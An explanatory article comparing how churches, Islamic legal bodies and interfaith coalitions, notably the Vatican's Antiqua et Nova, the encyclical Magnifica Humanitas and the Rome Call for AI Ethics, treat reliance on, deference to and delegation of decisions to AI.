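# Religious institutions' positions on trusting and deferring to artificial intelligence

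## Who speaks for religions on AI, and what trusting and deferring mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading medical scans, translating, answering questions or picking out military targets. Churches, Islamic legal bodies and interfaith coalitions have issued formal statements about AI since the 2010s, most of them since 2019. The statements cover jobs, privacy, children and war, and they repeatedly address how far people may trust what AI produces and which decisions, if any, people may hand over to it.

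Religious institutions' positions on AI are hard to compare because "trust", "rely on" and "delegate" mean different things in different texts, and because the texts carry very different authority. Newspapers can report both a letter from the pope and a vote at one annual meeting of Baptists as "the church's position on AI".

### Reliance, deference and delegation

**Reliance** means using a system's output as one input while still judging the matter oneself. For example, a diagnostic system may tell a doctor that a shadow on a patient's lung scan has an 80 per cent chance of being cancer. A doctor who relies on the system considers that figure, but she also looks at the scan again, remembers that the patient had pneumonia in the spring, and orders another test. She then reaches her own conclusion, which may differ from the system's.

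She may instead write "probable cancer" in the file because the system returned that result, either without forming her own view or despite the view she had formed. This is **deference**, which means accepting a system's answer in place of one's own judgement. Or hospital staff may set a cut-off score and connect the system to the booking software, so that every patient above the cut-off gets a biopsy appointment, every patient below it gets a reassuring letter, and no doctor opens the scan. This is **delegation**, which means giving a system the power to decide or act, so that no person decides the individual case.

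Reliance and deference look the same to an observer. In both cases the doctor sits at the same screen and signs the same form, and a doctor who relies on the system at the start of the day may well be deferring to it by her hundredth scan. A rule against deference is therefore much harder to enforce than a rule against delegation, because a hospital can check whether a doctor opened the file but can't easily check whether she thought about it.

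Deference can be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors or passengers to pilots. It is only loosely related to trust, if trust means expecting the system to do well. A doctor may think highly of a piece of software and still check every result, while a colleague who distrusts it may defer to it because too many patients are waiting.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor, correct, stop or overrule an AI system. It is compatible with delegation. For example, a hospital that lets software book biopsies may audit a sample every week and switch the software off if it misses too many tumours. Someone who asks for human oversight is therefore not necessarily asking for a human to decide each case.

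Religious authors rarely draw these distinctions explicitly, but their wording often implies them. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two departments of the Holy See (the pope's central government), welcomes AI as a help in diagnosis but insists that treatment decisions "should never be delegated to AI". It therefore allows reliance and forbids delegation. The note is less clear about a doctor who signs whatever the system proposes, but it seems to rule out habitual deference too, since the same paragraph requires medical staff to use all their skill and intelligence and an earlier one warns users against becoming "overly dependent".

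### Ability, accountability and standing

Why withhold deference from a machine at all? Religious bodies give reasons of three sorts, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The **argument from ability** is that people should not defer to AI because it judges badly or does not understand. The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* makes this argument when it says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The **argument from accountability** is that people should not defer because nobody would then answer for the decision. *Antiqua et Nova* makes this argument too, noting that the inner workings of large neural networks are hard to trace, which makes it difficult to determine who is responsible when an application does harm. The **argument from standing** is that only a person may make this kind of decision, however well a machine would make it. A secular parallel is voting,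 where software should not cast a citizen's ballot even if it could predict the vote with perfect accuracy.

Suppose the diagnostic system improves until it misses fewer cancers than any doctor. The argument from ability then fails, as far as it concerned performance. A critic may reply that the machine still does not understand what it gets right, but the critic then needs to explain why understanding matters when the answers are better without it. That explanation will probably rely on accountability or standing.

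Accuracy alone does less to weaken the argument from accountability, since even an excellent system makes some mistakes and someone should answer for them. Law can do more, because a legislature could make the hospital or the manufacturer liable for every missed tumour, and regulators could require records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. A payment from a manufacturer may not be the kind of accountability religious writers have in mind, but these measures can at least partly meet the demand.

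Better software and better laws do not weaken the argument from standing, because it depends on a premise about persons. For Jewish and Christian bodies, that premise is often the image of God, the teaching that human beings have a unique status given by God. Someone who does not share the premise needs another reason to accept the conclusion, and AI's error rates, however high, cannot provide one.

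It takes some care to tell which argument a text makes. The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* objects that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each attack, lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment". This sounds like an argument about ability, but the note also quotes Pope Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." If the objection rested only on missing capacity, a machine that acquired the capacity would be exempt, and "ever" would be too strong. The word makes sense only if the capacity belongs to persons alone. *Antiqua et Nova* does hold this view, stating elsewhere that only humans are moral agents, beings that can be held responsible for what they do.

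In June 2023, voters at the Southern Baptist Convention, an evangelical body, passed a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They accepted that these technologies will "even surpass human ability in particular ways" but kept moral responsibility with human beings. A high benchmark score therefore would not refute their position.

### What the documents are, and whom they bind

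The Catholic Church is the easiest case because one office can speak for all of it. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope and among the most authoritative papal documents. Encyclicals normally define no dogma, but Catholics still owe their teaching serious assent. Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican bulletin that announced it ten days later, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, which suggests he wants the new text to have similar standing.

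A doctrinal note ranks lower. Departments of the Holy See write it and the pope approves it, as Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* on 14 January 2025, two weeks before publication. That note is meant especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. The essay *AI and the Vatican* contrasts it with other notes of recent decades, which tended to correct errors or reaffirm disputed doctrine. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a piece also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. It is a good guide to Catholic thinking at the start of 2025 but, by that description, is unlikely to contain new commands.

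Neither kind of text binds anyone outside the church. Companies, governments and other religions can sign a pledge, but it binds only those who sign, and usually only by their word. The best-known example is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which a Vatican academy led in 2020 and which IBM and Microsoft signed. Even a coalition's own members may not sign its statement. According to Marianna Richardson's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (2026), a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, only 12 of the 38 countries in the Article 18 Alliance, a coalition for freedom of religion, signed its 2025 statement on AI. The United States, whose State Department supports the coalition, did not sign.

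Southern Baptists have no office like the pope's and don't want one. Local churches send "messengers" to the annual meeting of the Southern Baptist Convention, where they vote on resolutions. The Convention's *Resolutions* page defines a resolution as an expression of opinion or concern, which cannot direct the Convention's own agencies to act. The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* describes a resolution as "a snapshot in time" that is not Southern Baptist policy and cannot govern a local church unless that congregation chooses to affirm it. The board suspects that reporters who know only hierarchical churches keep missing this. The 2023 resolution is therefore decent evidence of what the messengers in New Orleans that June were willing to vote for, but weak evidence of what a particular pastor will let a chatbot do.

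In Islamic law, a fatwa is an opinion from a qualified scholar, called a mufti, whereas a *qarār* is a collective ruling from a council of jurists. Mohiuddin, Suleman and colleagues (2020) explain in *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support?* that fatwas do not bind unless a state backs them, and that individuals may choose among them. They draw on Sunni material. Among Twelver Shia, the largest Shia branch, lay believers ordinarily choose one senior jurist and follow that jurist's rulings.

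The most prominent council to rule on AI is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence), an organ of the 57-member Organization of Islamic Cooperation. Under its statute, each member state nominates one jurist, scholars from elsewhere may fill up to a third of the seats, and a majority of those voting decides. The statute also provides that the Academy is to be fully independent of the member states and aims to become the world's leading reference on Islamic law. In 2025, its *Resolution No. 262 (7/26) Shari‘ah Governance in Contemporary Islamic Financial Institutions* called for the Academy's resolutions to count as a supreme reference in Islamic finance, which suggests that not everyone already follows them.

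Scholars of Islamic law disagree about how much authority a majority vote of jurists carries. Such a vote is a form of collective *ijtihad*, where *ijtihad* means a qualified jurist's own reasoning from the sources to a ruling. True consensus, *ijmāʿ*, carries far more authority, but on the mainstream view a single competent dissenter prevents it. *Collective Ijtihad* (Othman, 2024) describes two views of a council's majority. Some contemporary scholars argue that total consensus never really existed, even among the Prophet's companions, so a council's majority is the only consensus possible. Others give the majority more weight than a lone scholar but hold that it falls short of certainty. Depending on which view is right, a Muslim who ignores an Academy resolution on AI may be setting aside something close to consensus or only a strong opinion.

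A responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law, and its reach depends largely on who accepts that rabbi as an authority. A church handbook is an administrative document that the leadership uses to tell its own officers and members how to proceed, and can revise at any time. It has less theological weight than an encyclical but may well affect everyday practice more. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which has a single governing hierarchy, added guidance on AI to its General Handbook in 2025.

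### Who can say that "Islam" or "Judaism" holds a view

Several religious traditions have no single authority that can speak for them on AI. Sunni Islam has many councils and muftis but no office above them all. Judaism has no central authority either, and Eastern Orthodoxy is a group of self-governing churches. Richardson found no single official Sikh statement on AI, and reports that Buddhist attitudes range from alarm about greed and ignorance to welcoming robot monks.

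Her paper also shows how easily individuals' views can fill such a gap. She acknowledges that some entries rest on individual members of a tradition because no formal statement exists. Under "Muslim Concerns" she cites a visiting scholar at Cambridge and a journalist, but leaves out the Fiqh Academy's resolution of the year before. The Hindu entry reports the declaration of an AI summit that India hosted. The only person she names under "Shinto Concerns" is Audrey Tang, whom she identifies as Taiwan's minister of digital affairs. These people may all be right about AI, but a reader who took Tang's views for Shinto teaching would be misled.

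Disagreement also has practical consequences. *General approaches to ethical reasoning in Islamic biomedical ethics discourse* describes contradictory fatwas on the same question, sometimes within one country, which leave doctors and patients to work out which to follow. Some general statements about a religion are still legitimate. Mohiuddin and colleagues collected sixteen Sunni rulings on ending life support, eight from individual muftis and eight from councils, and found that nearly all allow it under certain conditions. One jurist, answering a question about a patient in great pain who wished to die, ruled it out. This evidence supports the claim that most of the published Sunni rulings they found permit ending life support, but not the broader claim that Islam permits it.

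David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Jewish thought and technology whom Richardson consulted, expects the distinctive Jewish contribution to come more from communal practice, such as the ways communities have adapted technology to the Sabbath, than from abstract theology. If he is right, a search for an official Jewish position on deferring to AI would miss most of the relevant evidence.

An encyclical settles what the Catholic Church teaches, but it doesn't show what Catholics think or do.

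### Timeline, 2013–2026

Richardson traces the Holy See's campaign against autonomous weapons to a statement at the United Nations in 2013. The other dates here also come from her paper, except where an issuing body's own text gives them.

| Date | Document | Issuing body or speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Statement at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Holy See |
| 2019 | Evangelical Statement of Principles on AI | Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention |
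| 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | Pontifical Academy for Life, with other signatories |
| June 2023 | Statement on the Unregulated Development of Artificial Intelligence | World Council of Churches |
| 13–14 June 2023 | On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies | Messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention |
| 14 June 2024 | Address to the G7 on artificial intelligence | Pope Francis |
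| 2024 | Signing of the Rome Call in Hiroshima | Representatives of Eastern religions |
| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Two departments of the Vatican |
| 4–8 May 2025 | International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | Council of the Academy, meeting in Doha |
| May 2025 | Letter to President Trump on AI | Evangelical leaders, among them Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez |
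| 2025 | Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World | ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organisation |
| 2025 | General Handbook, updated on AI | The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints |
| March 2026 | Document on AI, transhumanism and posthumanism | International Theological Commission of the Holy See |
| 15 May 2026 (announced 25 May) | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Pope Leo XIV |

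## The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short declaration of principles that companies, governments, universities and religious bodies can sign. It grew out of contacts between the Vatican and American technology companies that began in 2016 and 2017. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and former engineer who advised Pope Francis on AI, describes these contacts in an interview with Tews (2025), *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He recalls that at a private audience in 2019, one executive showed Francis a highlighted copy of one of the pope's speeches on young people and digital technology, and told him that the industry was scared too. McClenahan (2024) reports that Benanti and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, met at the Vatican at about that time while working on the Call. Microsoft therefore seems to have contributed to the text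 it later signed.

The Rome Call was signed on 28 February 2020. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed for the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that studies bioethics. Smith signed for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano for the Italian government's innovation ministry. The organisers held the ceremony just outside the Vatican and named the document after Rome because, Benanti explains, they wanted something non-denominational and "minimally acceptable to everyone".

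### Three areas and six principles

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has sections on ethics, education and rights, followed by a numbered list of six principles. Some later summaries appear to list seven, because they separate security from privacy.

The ethics section starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Rome Call holds that all people are equal in dignity, so algorithms must not discriminate against them, and that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. The word "God" does not appear in the text. The education section calls for new school curricula and for offline services for elderly people during the digital transition. The rights section describes legal regulation as indispensable "in some cases", singles out facial recognition as a technology that needs new rules, and proposes considering a "duty of explanation"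 for automated decisions.

Benanti likes to illustrate the Call with a machine that grants or refuses bank loans. The first of the Call's six principles is transparency, which says that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable. The bank would have to be able to state why its software turned an applicant down, perhaps because her debts were too high for her income. The journalist Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, objected that the drafters had not specified who must be able to understand the explanation. The rights section partly addresses this, since it requires systems to offer "individuals" information about the logic behind decisions. Kahn also objected that some of the most effective algorithms are very hard to interpret. This objection is harder to meet, because "in principle" leaves it unclear whether the bank must give up an accurate model for one that it can explain.

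Inclusion means considering everyone's needs, so the bank would have to think about applicants who have no credit history or no smartphone. Impartiality would require it to check whether the software refuses members of one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy members of another. But the Call doesn't specify a measure of bias, and different measures can conflict. If two groups repay at different rates, a bank that equalises their approval rates will usually have to accept riskier borrowers from one group than from the other.

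The reliability principle, that AI systems "must be able to work reliably", is close to a tautology. Presumably the loan software should predict defaults about as well in a recession as it did in testing, but Kahn points out that researchers disagree about what standard to use. The security and privacy principle would require the bank to protect applicants' records and stop outsiders from tampering with the scores.

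Under the remaining principle, responsibility, those who design and deploy AI must proceed "with responsibility and transparency". This puts a duty on both the bank and its software supplier, but doesn't settle which of them is accountable to an applicant whom the system wrongly refused. The summary on the Call's own website, the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, is much stronger and requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. The interfaith organisation Religions for Peace uses nearly the same words in its *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026). These summaries give readers a clear argument from accountability that the 2020 text only hints at.

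### Algorethics and trust by design

**Algorethics** is the Call's word for building ethical principles into AI from the design stage. Benanti also uses it in a more technical sense in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*. If a machine can grant or deny someone a loan or a legal right, he argues, moral values have to become computable so that the machine can take account of them. A bank's lending software, for instance, might need a numerical limit on how far its error rates may differ between groups.

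Algorethics implies that a system earns trust through the principles that go into its design, whereas people usually come to trust a tool because it has worked well before. The Call was meant to get governments, UN agencies, researchers and campaigners to agree on those principles. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) records Kelly's prediction at the signing that society would trust AI more once people saw it "built on a foundation of ethics" and saw companies facing questions of trust and responsibility directly.

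This view has some merit, since a new system has no record and a good record can mislead. Loan software, for example, can achieve excellent repayment rates by refusing everyone from poor districts. But careful designers also build systems that fail, and it takes testing to discover the failures. Kelly's prediction is also about what would make people trust AI more, not what would make AI trustworthy.

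*Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the recommender systems that choose what people see online, notes that the Call's principles are difficult to turn into a design and that ethical views differ between cultures. It also criticises Gabriel's model of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend) for resting on consensus instead of objective principles, since systems might then behave inconsistently from one region to another. The Call seems open to the same criticism. Its Catholic sponsors believe in objective moral principles, but they could hardly have required IBM to share that belief before signing.

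### What the Call leaves unsaid about human decisions

The Call sets few requirements about who should make decisions. It says technology should support human beings and not gradually replace them. It also warns that algorithms could narrow people's freedom, and it expresses hope that explanations will make "computer-aided" decisions more valid. But it does not require a person to decide any kind of case, review a machine's answer or be able to overrule it. A bank could let software decide every loan application without human review and still satisfy all six principles. The Call therefore permits delegation, and at most implies human oversight through the principle of responsibility.

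The Rome Call does not address deference. A loan officer who approves whatever the software proposes breaks none of its principles. Explanations might even encourage her to defer, since a plausible reason gives her less cause to look further. In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020), published on the day of the signing, Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, warned that people who hand decisions to automated systems may become less skilled at making them. This could happen even if the systems were transparent, impartial and reliable.

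Church leaders have since added limits that the Call's text lacks. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), Pope Francis told signatories that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who succeeded Paglia at the Academy, spoke on 25 May 2026, the day the Vatican announced *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), he found "very strong confirmation" of the Call in current debates and insisted that AI "cannot decide on its own what is right".

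The wish for a text that everyone could sign probably explains part of the gap, since Microsoft or the Italian state could not be expected to endorse a Catholic argument from standing. But it doesn't explain all of it, because secular signatories could have accepted a right to human review of one's case on grounds of accountability, without any theology.

### Who has signed

In April 2021 Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit based at the Academy, to promote the Call. The next signatories included eight universities, which arranged to sign together in October 2022 (University of Notre Dame, *Notre Dame to sign Rome Call for AI Ethics*).

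Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. The FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) names as signatories Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, secretary general of a peace forum in Abu Dhabi. Benanti describes it as the first document on which the three Abrahamic religions agreed. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed on 30 April 2024 on behalf of the Church of England, not the wider Anglican Communion, according to Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics*.

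The largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís were among those represented. Benanti later spoke of 21 religions. The press office also argues that the Call represents most people on the planet, because 85 per cent of them identify with a religion and leaders from all the major religions have signed. This doesn't follow, since few of the signatories could bind their own traditions and most believers have probably never heard of the document.

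The signatories also differed in emphasis. In statements the Holy See Press Office published the day before, Weisz hoped that AI would deepen "our connection to the divine", while Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the United Arab Emirates' fatwa council, emphasized that its harms and benefits are mixed.

At Hiroshima, Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI. The full text, in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, restates the six principles for this technology. Transparency means that users can immediately recognise what a machine has generated, and accountability means standards for certifying where digital content comes from and tracing its history. Inclusion covers respect for different cultures and languages. These measures would help someone judge whether a photograph is real, but they would do less to help someone decide how far to believe an answer she knows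 a chatbot wrote. The addendum gives no guidance on that decision or on human oversight, although chatbots had made deference an everyday issue by 2024.

Technology companies have joined slowly. ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge* reported the first major addition, Cisco, in 2024. The chipmaker Qualcomm signed on 13 June 2025. The business software company Salesforce signed on 27 October 2025, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

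The supporters added since then are small. In January 2026 the RenAIssance Foundation listed the Roya Institute for Global Justice and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya. The foundation's news page reports a cooperation agreement between the Academy and the Abu Dhabi forum in November 2026 but, as of 5 December 2026, no technology company after Salesforce. Google, Facebook and Amazon, which Kahn noticed were missing in 2020, are still not among the companies the foundation has announced, and neither are OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation doesn't name every supporter in its press releases, but it would almost certainly have announced one of these.

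### The charge of ethics-washing

Within days of the Call's release, critics described it as ethics-washing, which means making ethical promises in place of real changes. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) observed that the six principles were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's own. On this view, the companies gained the pope's blessing for principles they already professed, and could use it to persuade legislators that the industry polices itself. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Axios, wanted binding and detailed policies instead. Her institute's recommendations included access for outside researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

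Kahn gave the example of Microsoft, which had recently won a large Pentagon cloud contract under which it would run military AI applications. Some of that work, such as targeted killing by drone, might not fit the Vatican's principles. Neither Microsoft nor IBM had committed to policing what customers ran on its cloud.

The conditions for joining do little to address the critics' concerns. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* asks organisations to make concrete commitments, report on what they have done and publicise the Call. It seeks only organisations whose policies do not conflict with the principles. In return, they join a network and get visibility on the foundation's website. The page mentions no audit, deadline or penalty, and each company in effect chooses its own commitments and reports on itself.

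The charge that the Call helps companies avoid regulation seems overstated, since the text calls for new regulation and IBM was itself asking for "targeted regulation" at the time. The Next Web argued that companies had come to see new rules as inevitable and wanted to shape them. That may be true, but it criticizes the companies' motives more than the Call.

Defenders mostly concede that the Call has no means of enforcement and reply that it was never meant to have any. Paglia called the first signing "a starting point", and added that signing affects a company's costs and how it develops and distributes its products. Benanti told Tews that the Call is "like a cultural movement", that making it operational is a very different task, and that it will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more. This defence was reasonable in 2020. A shared text also gives outsiders principles to hold a signatory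 to, as when a journalist asks Microsoft how a military contract fits them. But the defence gets weaker with each year without a next step, and a cultural effect is so hard to measure that almost no evidence could count against it.

Paglia's claim about costs is easier to check, but so far no evidence has surfaced that a signatory changed a product or policy because of the Call. When IBM reaffirmed its commitment in 2024, it attributed its approach to principles it had introduced in 2018 and to its own AI ethics board. Microsoft claimed that its internal ethics committee had led it to turn down significant sales, but it gave no details and did not credit the Call. A cancelled contract or a redesigned product would be good evidence if the company named the Call as the reason.

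A working group of the Canadian Council of Churches, which builds no AI, signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* in October 2024. Its promises, among the most specific made publicly, were to keep studying the ethics of AI, educate its member churches about the six principles, and spend six to twelve months encouraging a partner group at the World Council of Churches to consider signing too.

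## Catholic teaching on which decisions must stay with people

Unlike the Rome Call, Catholic documents from 2025 and 2026 reserve some decisions for people. Their reasoning starts from what a decision is.

### Machines choose, people decide

The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* builds on the premise that only human beings are moral agents (no. 39), and adds that only a human can listen to conscience and follow it. For Catholics, conscience is more than skill at working out what is right. Speaking at the launch of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Cardinal Michael Czerny (2026) recalled the Second Vatican Council's description of conscience as the place where a person is alone with God. He concluded that being God's partner in a covenant is part of the human vocation, an argument based purely on human standing.

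In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued that artificial agents can be moral agents too. According to *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), they thought that ethicists had left individuals with too much responsibility, and that extending moral agency only to governments and corporations was still too centred on humans. Their disagreement with the Vatican's drafters is partly about words, because the drafters define a moral agent by its responsibility, which Floridi and Sanders did not require.

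*Antiqua et Nova* (no. 44) holds that only persons can be the full moral cause of anything, so it must be possible to identify the people behind a system's results. Ultimate responsibility must rest with human decision-makers, and someone must be accountable for the use of AI at each stage. An essay in the forum of Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church, a network of moral theologians, describes the fear behind this position, which is that responsibility spreads among programmers, companies and users until nobody can tell who bears it.

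Other writers have reached similar conclusions on secular grounds. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a gap in responsibility that goes unnoticed because people wrongly hold the machine responsible. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) proposes viewing AI as the outcome of a political process, so that people can ask whether those who set it up acted legitimately and correctly. A reader can therefore accept no. 44 even if they reject no. 39.

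*Antiqua et Nova* adds in no. 45 that even systems whose workings nobody can reconstruct pursue goals that people gave them, though human control may weaken as the systems learn more independently. In no. 46 it quotes Pope Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". A route planner, for example, chooses the faster of two roads. A woman working out whether to move her father into a care home may also compare costs and distances, but she then commits herself to a decision and has to live with it.

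If that is what deciding means, then nobody decides when an office hands its decisions to software. The document holds that people who use AI and follow its results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it. The same paragraph warns against over-dependence, which concerns deference more than delegation. The only reason the paragraph gives for this warning is that society already relies heavily on technology, which is a rather thin argument.

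Taken alone, no. 44 of *Antiqua et Nova* would let a hospital board install software that treats every patient without a doctor, provided that the board answered for the results. No. 74 rules this out by banning the delegation of treatment decisions. It bases the ban on accountability, since doctors answer for their patients, but the board could answer for them too. The ban makes more sense if patients are owed a person's judgement, which is an argument from standing. No. 73 supports this reading, because it warns that replacing the relationship between patients and carers would deepen the loneliness of illness.

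*Antiqua et Nova* is milder on social and economic decisions, where it calls for caution but does not forbid delegation. No. 94 quotes Francis's advice to be "cautious about delegating judgments" to algorithms that rate people on their characteristics and past behaviour. The advice rests partly on doubts about the algorithms' ability, since their data can carry society's prejudices, and partly on the fact that people can change.

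### The oracle and the friend

In January 2026 the new pope, Leo XIV, addressed everyday users of AI in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), his message for the church's World Day of Social Communications. He warned against "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend or an oracle for every kind of advice. Such unquestioning reliance is deference as defined above.

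People defer to an oracle because they think it knows everything, and to a friend because they think the friend is on their side. Leo observes that chatbots are always available and excessively "affectionate", and that they can shape people's emotions unnoticed.

He bases part of his case on the limits of what AI can do, writing that systems that present statistical probability as knowledge offer at best approximations of the truth, and sometimes delusions. He therefore wants schools and adult courses to teach people to check the sources an AI system gives them against something outside the system.

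The rest of Leo's case would hold even if AI were always accurate. He writes that what matters is what people can achieve by growing in humanity, whatever machines will be able to do. He compares surrendering one's mental capacities to a machine with burying one's talents, as the servant does in Jesus's parable. This argument is partly a prediction that people who stop thinking for themselves will get worse at it, and partly a claim that God gives each person the task of thinking. Psychologists can test only the prediction. The claim about God comes close to the argument from standing, but the argument as a whole doesn't fit neatly under ability, accountability or standing. At the encyclical's launch, the theologian Lushombo (2026) raised a communal version, worrying that people will go to AI to learn when they could learn from one another, and that communities will lose what they have inherited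 together.

The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrine office, extends this worry in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). Its members approved the text unanimously before Leo approved its publication. They accept in no. 46 that delegating calculation, reasoning and translation could dull people's minds, but they see a greater danger that people will come to recognise only what AI can process as knowledge. Questions about meaning or ethics would then look like matters of taste. A small example would be a school that stopped setting essays because its software graded them badly.

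The Commission expresses "serious doubts" in no. 40 about automated decisions on medical care, loans, mortgages, insurance, criminal trials, prisoners' sentences, police work and military attacks. The members don't specify which of these decisions they would forbid. They have doubts because the data may be unreliable and because nobody can see which biases or powerful interests shaped the programmers' criteria. Better data and more disclosure could partly address both concerns.

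The Commission is less convincing on the technology. It links artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything human intelligence does, to the future development of quantum processors, but AI has so far advanced on conventional chips.

### What the encyclical adds

Leo turns to AI in the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he offers only a few elements for moral and social judgement (no. 97). He acknowledges that anything written about AI quickly becomes outdated and that even its designers only partly understand it (no. 98). He writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Engineers set up a training process, and the internal structure that produces the answers develops as the system adjusts to its data.

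This complicates accountability. An engineer can answer for a beam in a bridge because she knows why she put it there. Developers who cannot explain why their model rejected an applicant can answer for releasing it, and perhaps for testing it too little, but not for the reasons for the rejection.

Leo is much more confident in no. 99. He writes that AI imitates certain functions of human intelligence and is often faster than people, but has no experiences, body or moral conscience and does not understand what it produces. He mixes an argument about how well a machine can judge, based on its lack of understanding, with one about whether it may judge at all, based on its lack of conscience and responsibility.

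Leo then calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and says it invites too much trust because it is easy to use, appears objective and simulates human communication. These features mainly explain why people defer to AI, and they would apply to bad systems as much as to good ones. An official who would argue with a colleague may not argue with a score of 0.82, because a number seems impartial. Leo's remedy for apparent objectivity is to look at who made the system and how. *Disarming AI* (2026), an analysis from ICLRS, a centre for law and religion at Brigham Young University, reads no. 104 as a demand to examine a system's design and the view of the individual and of society built into it.

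Leo insists that someone must answer for decisions about jobs, credit and services. The ICLRS reads no. 105 as requiring specific individuals to remain accountable for the outcomes a system produces. In a passage on the economy quoted by OSV News, Leo adds that such decisions must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". These arguments rest on accountability, and a government could write most of these requirements into law without a religious justification.

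The rest of the passage, up to no. 110, is about institutions. Leo calls for law, independent oversight and at times a slower pace, and he denies that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. This is similar to the argument from standing, except that he applies it to people. A company may be very good at building AI and still have no right to set the terms on which others live. He extends this point to the alignment of AI systems in no. 107. He treats lethal decisions separately and more strictly in nos. 197 to 200.

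Much of the new teaching since 2025 is political. Filipović had complained that *Antiqua et Nova* noted the concentration of power in a few companies but didn't discuss what to do about it. Leo gives at least an outline of an answer. He also pays more attention to the people affected by AI decisions. The 2025 note mostly stressed that those who make and use AI remain responsible, and the encyclical adds that a rejected applicant should be able to object. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* instead identifies the encyclical's scope and authority as the main change.

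The Vatican has become firmer about what machines cannot do. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) states that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, and Leo omits that qualifier in no. 99 of his encyclical. He also says less about the more distant future. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* points out that the earlier note discussed AGI and catastrophic risk, and finds the encyclical soft in comparison.

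### Is Leo too sure that machines do not understand?

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch and reopened the question that no. 99 seems to settle. He said that researchers who study the inside of AI models keep finding structures that mirror results from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that work like joy or fear. He added that he did not know what this meant.

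The philosopher Joshua Hochschild agrees with Leo that AI is not conscious, but concedes in the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn't Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026) that the encyclical gives no argument for this. Leo could have cited the doctrine that God creates each human soul directly, or the Aristotelian view that a human being is a single whole, irreducible to its material parts, whose mind grasps universal concepts that no physical thing contains. He could also have appealed to common sense, since nobody thinks that a camera really sees colour. Hochschild doubts that common sense can still settle the matter, because many people in the technology industry find it just as obvious that minds come from physical patterns. He credits Leo with forcing a conversation by not defending his answer.

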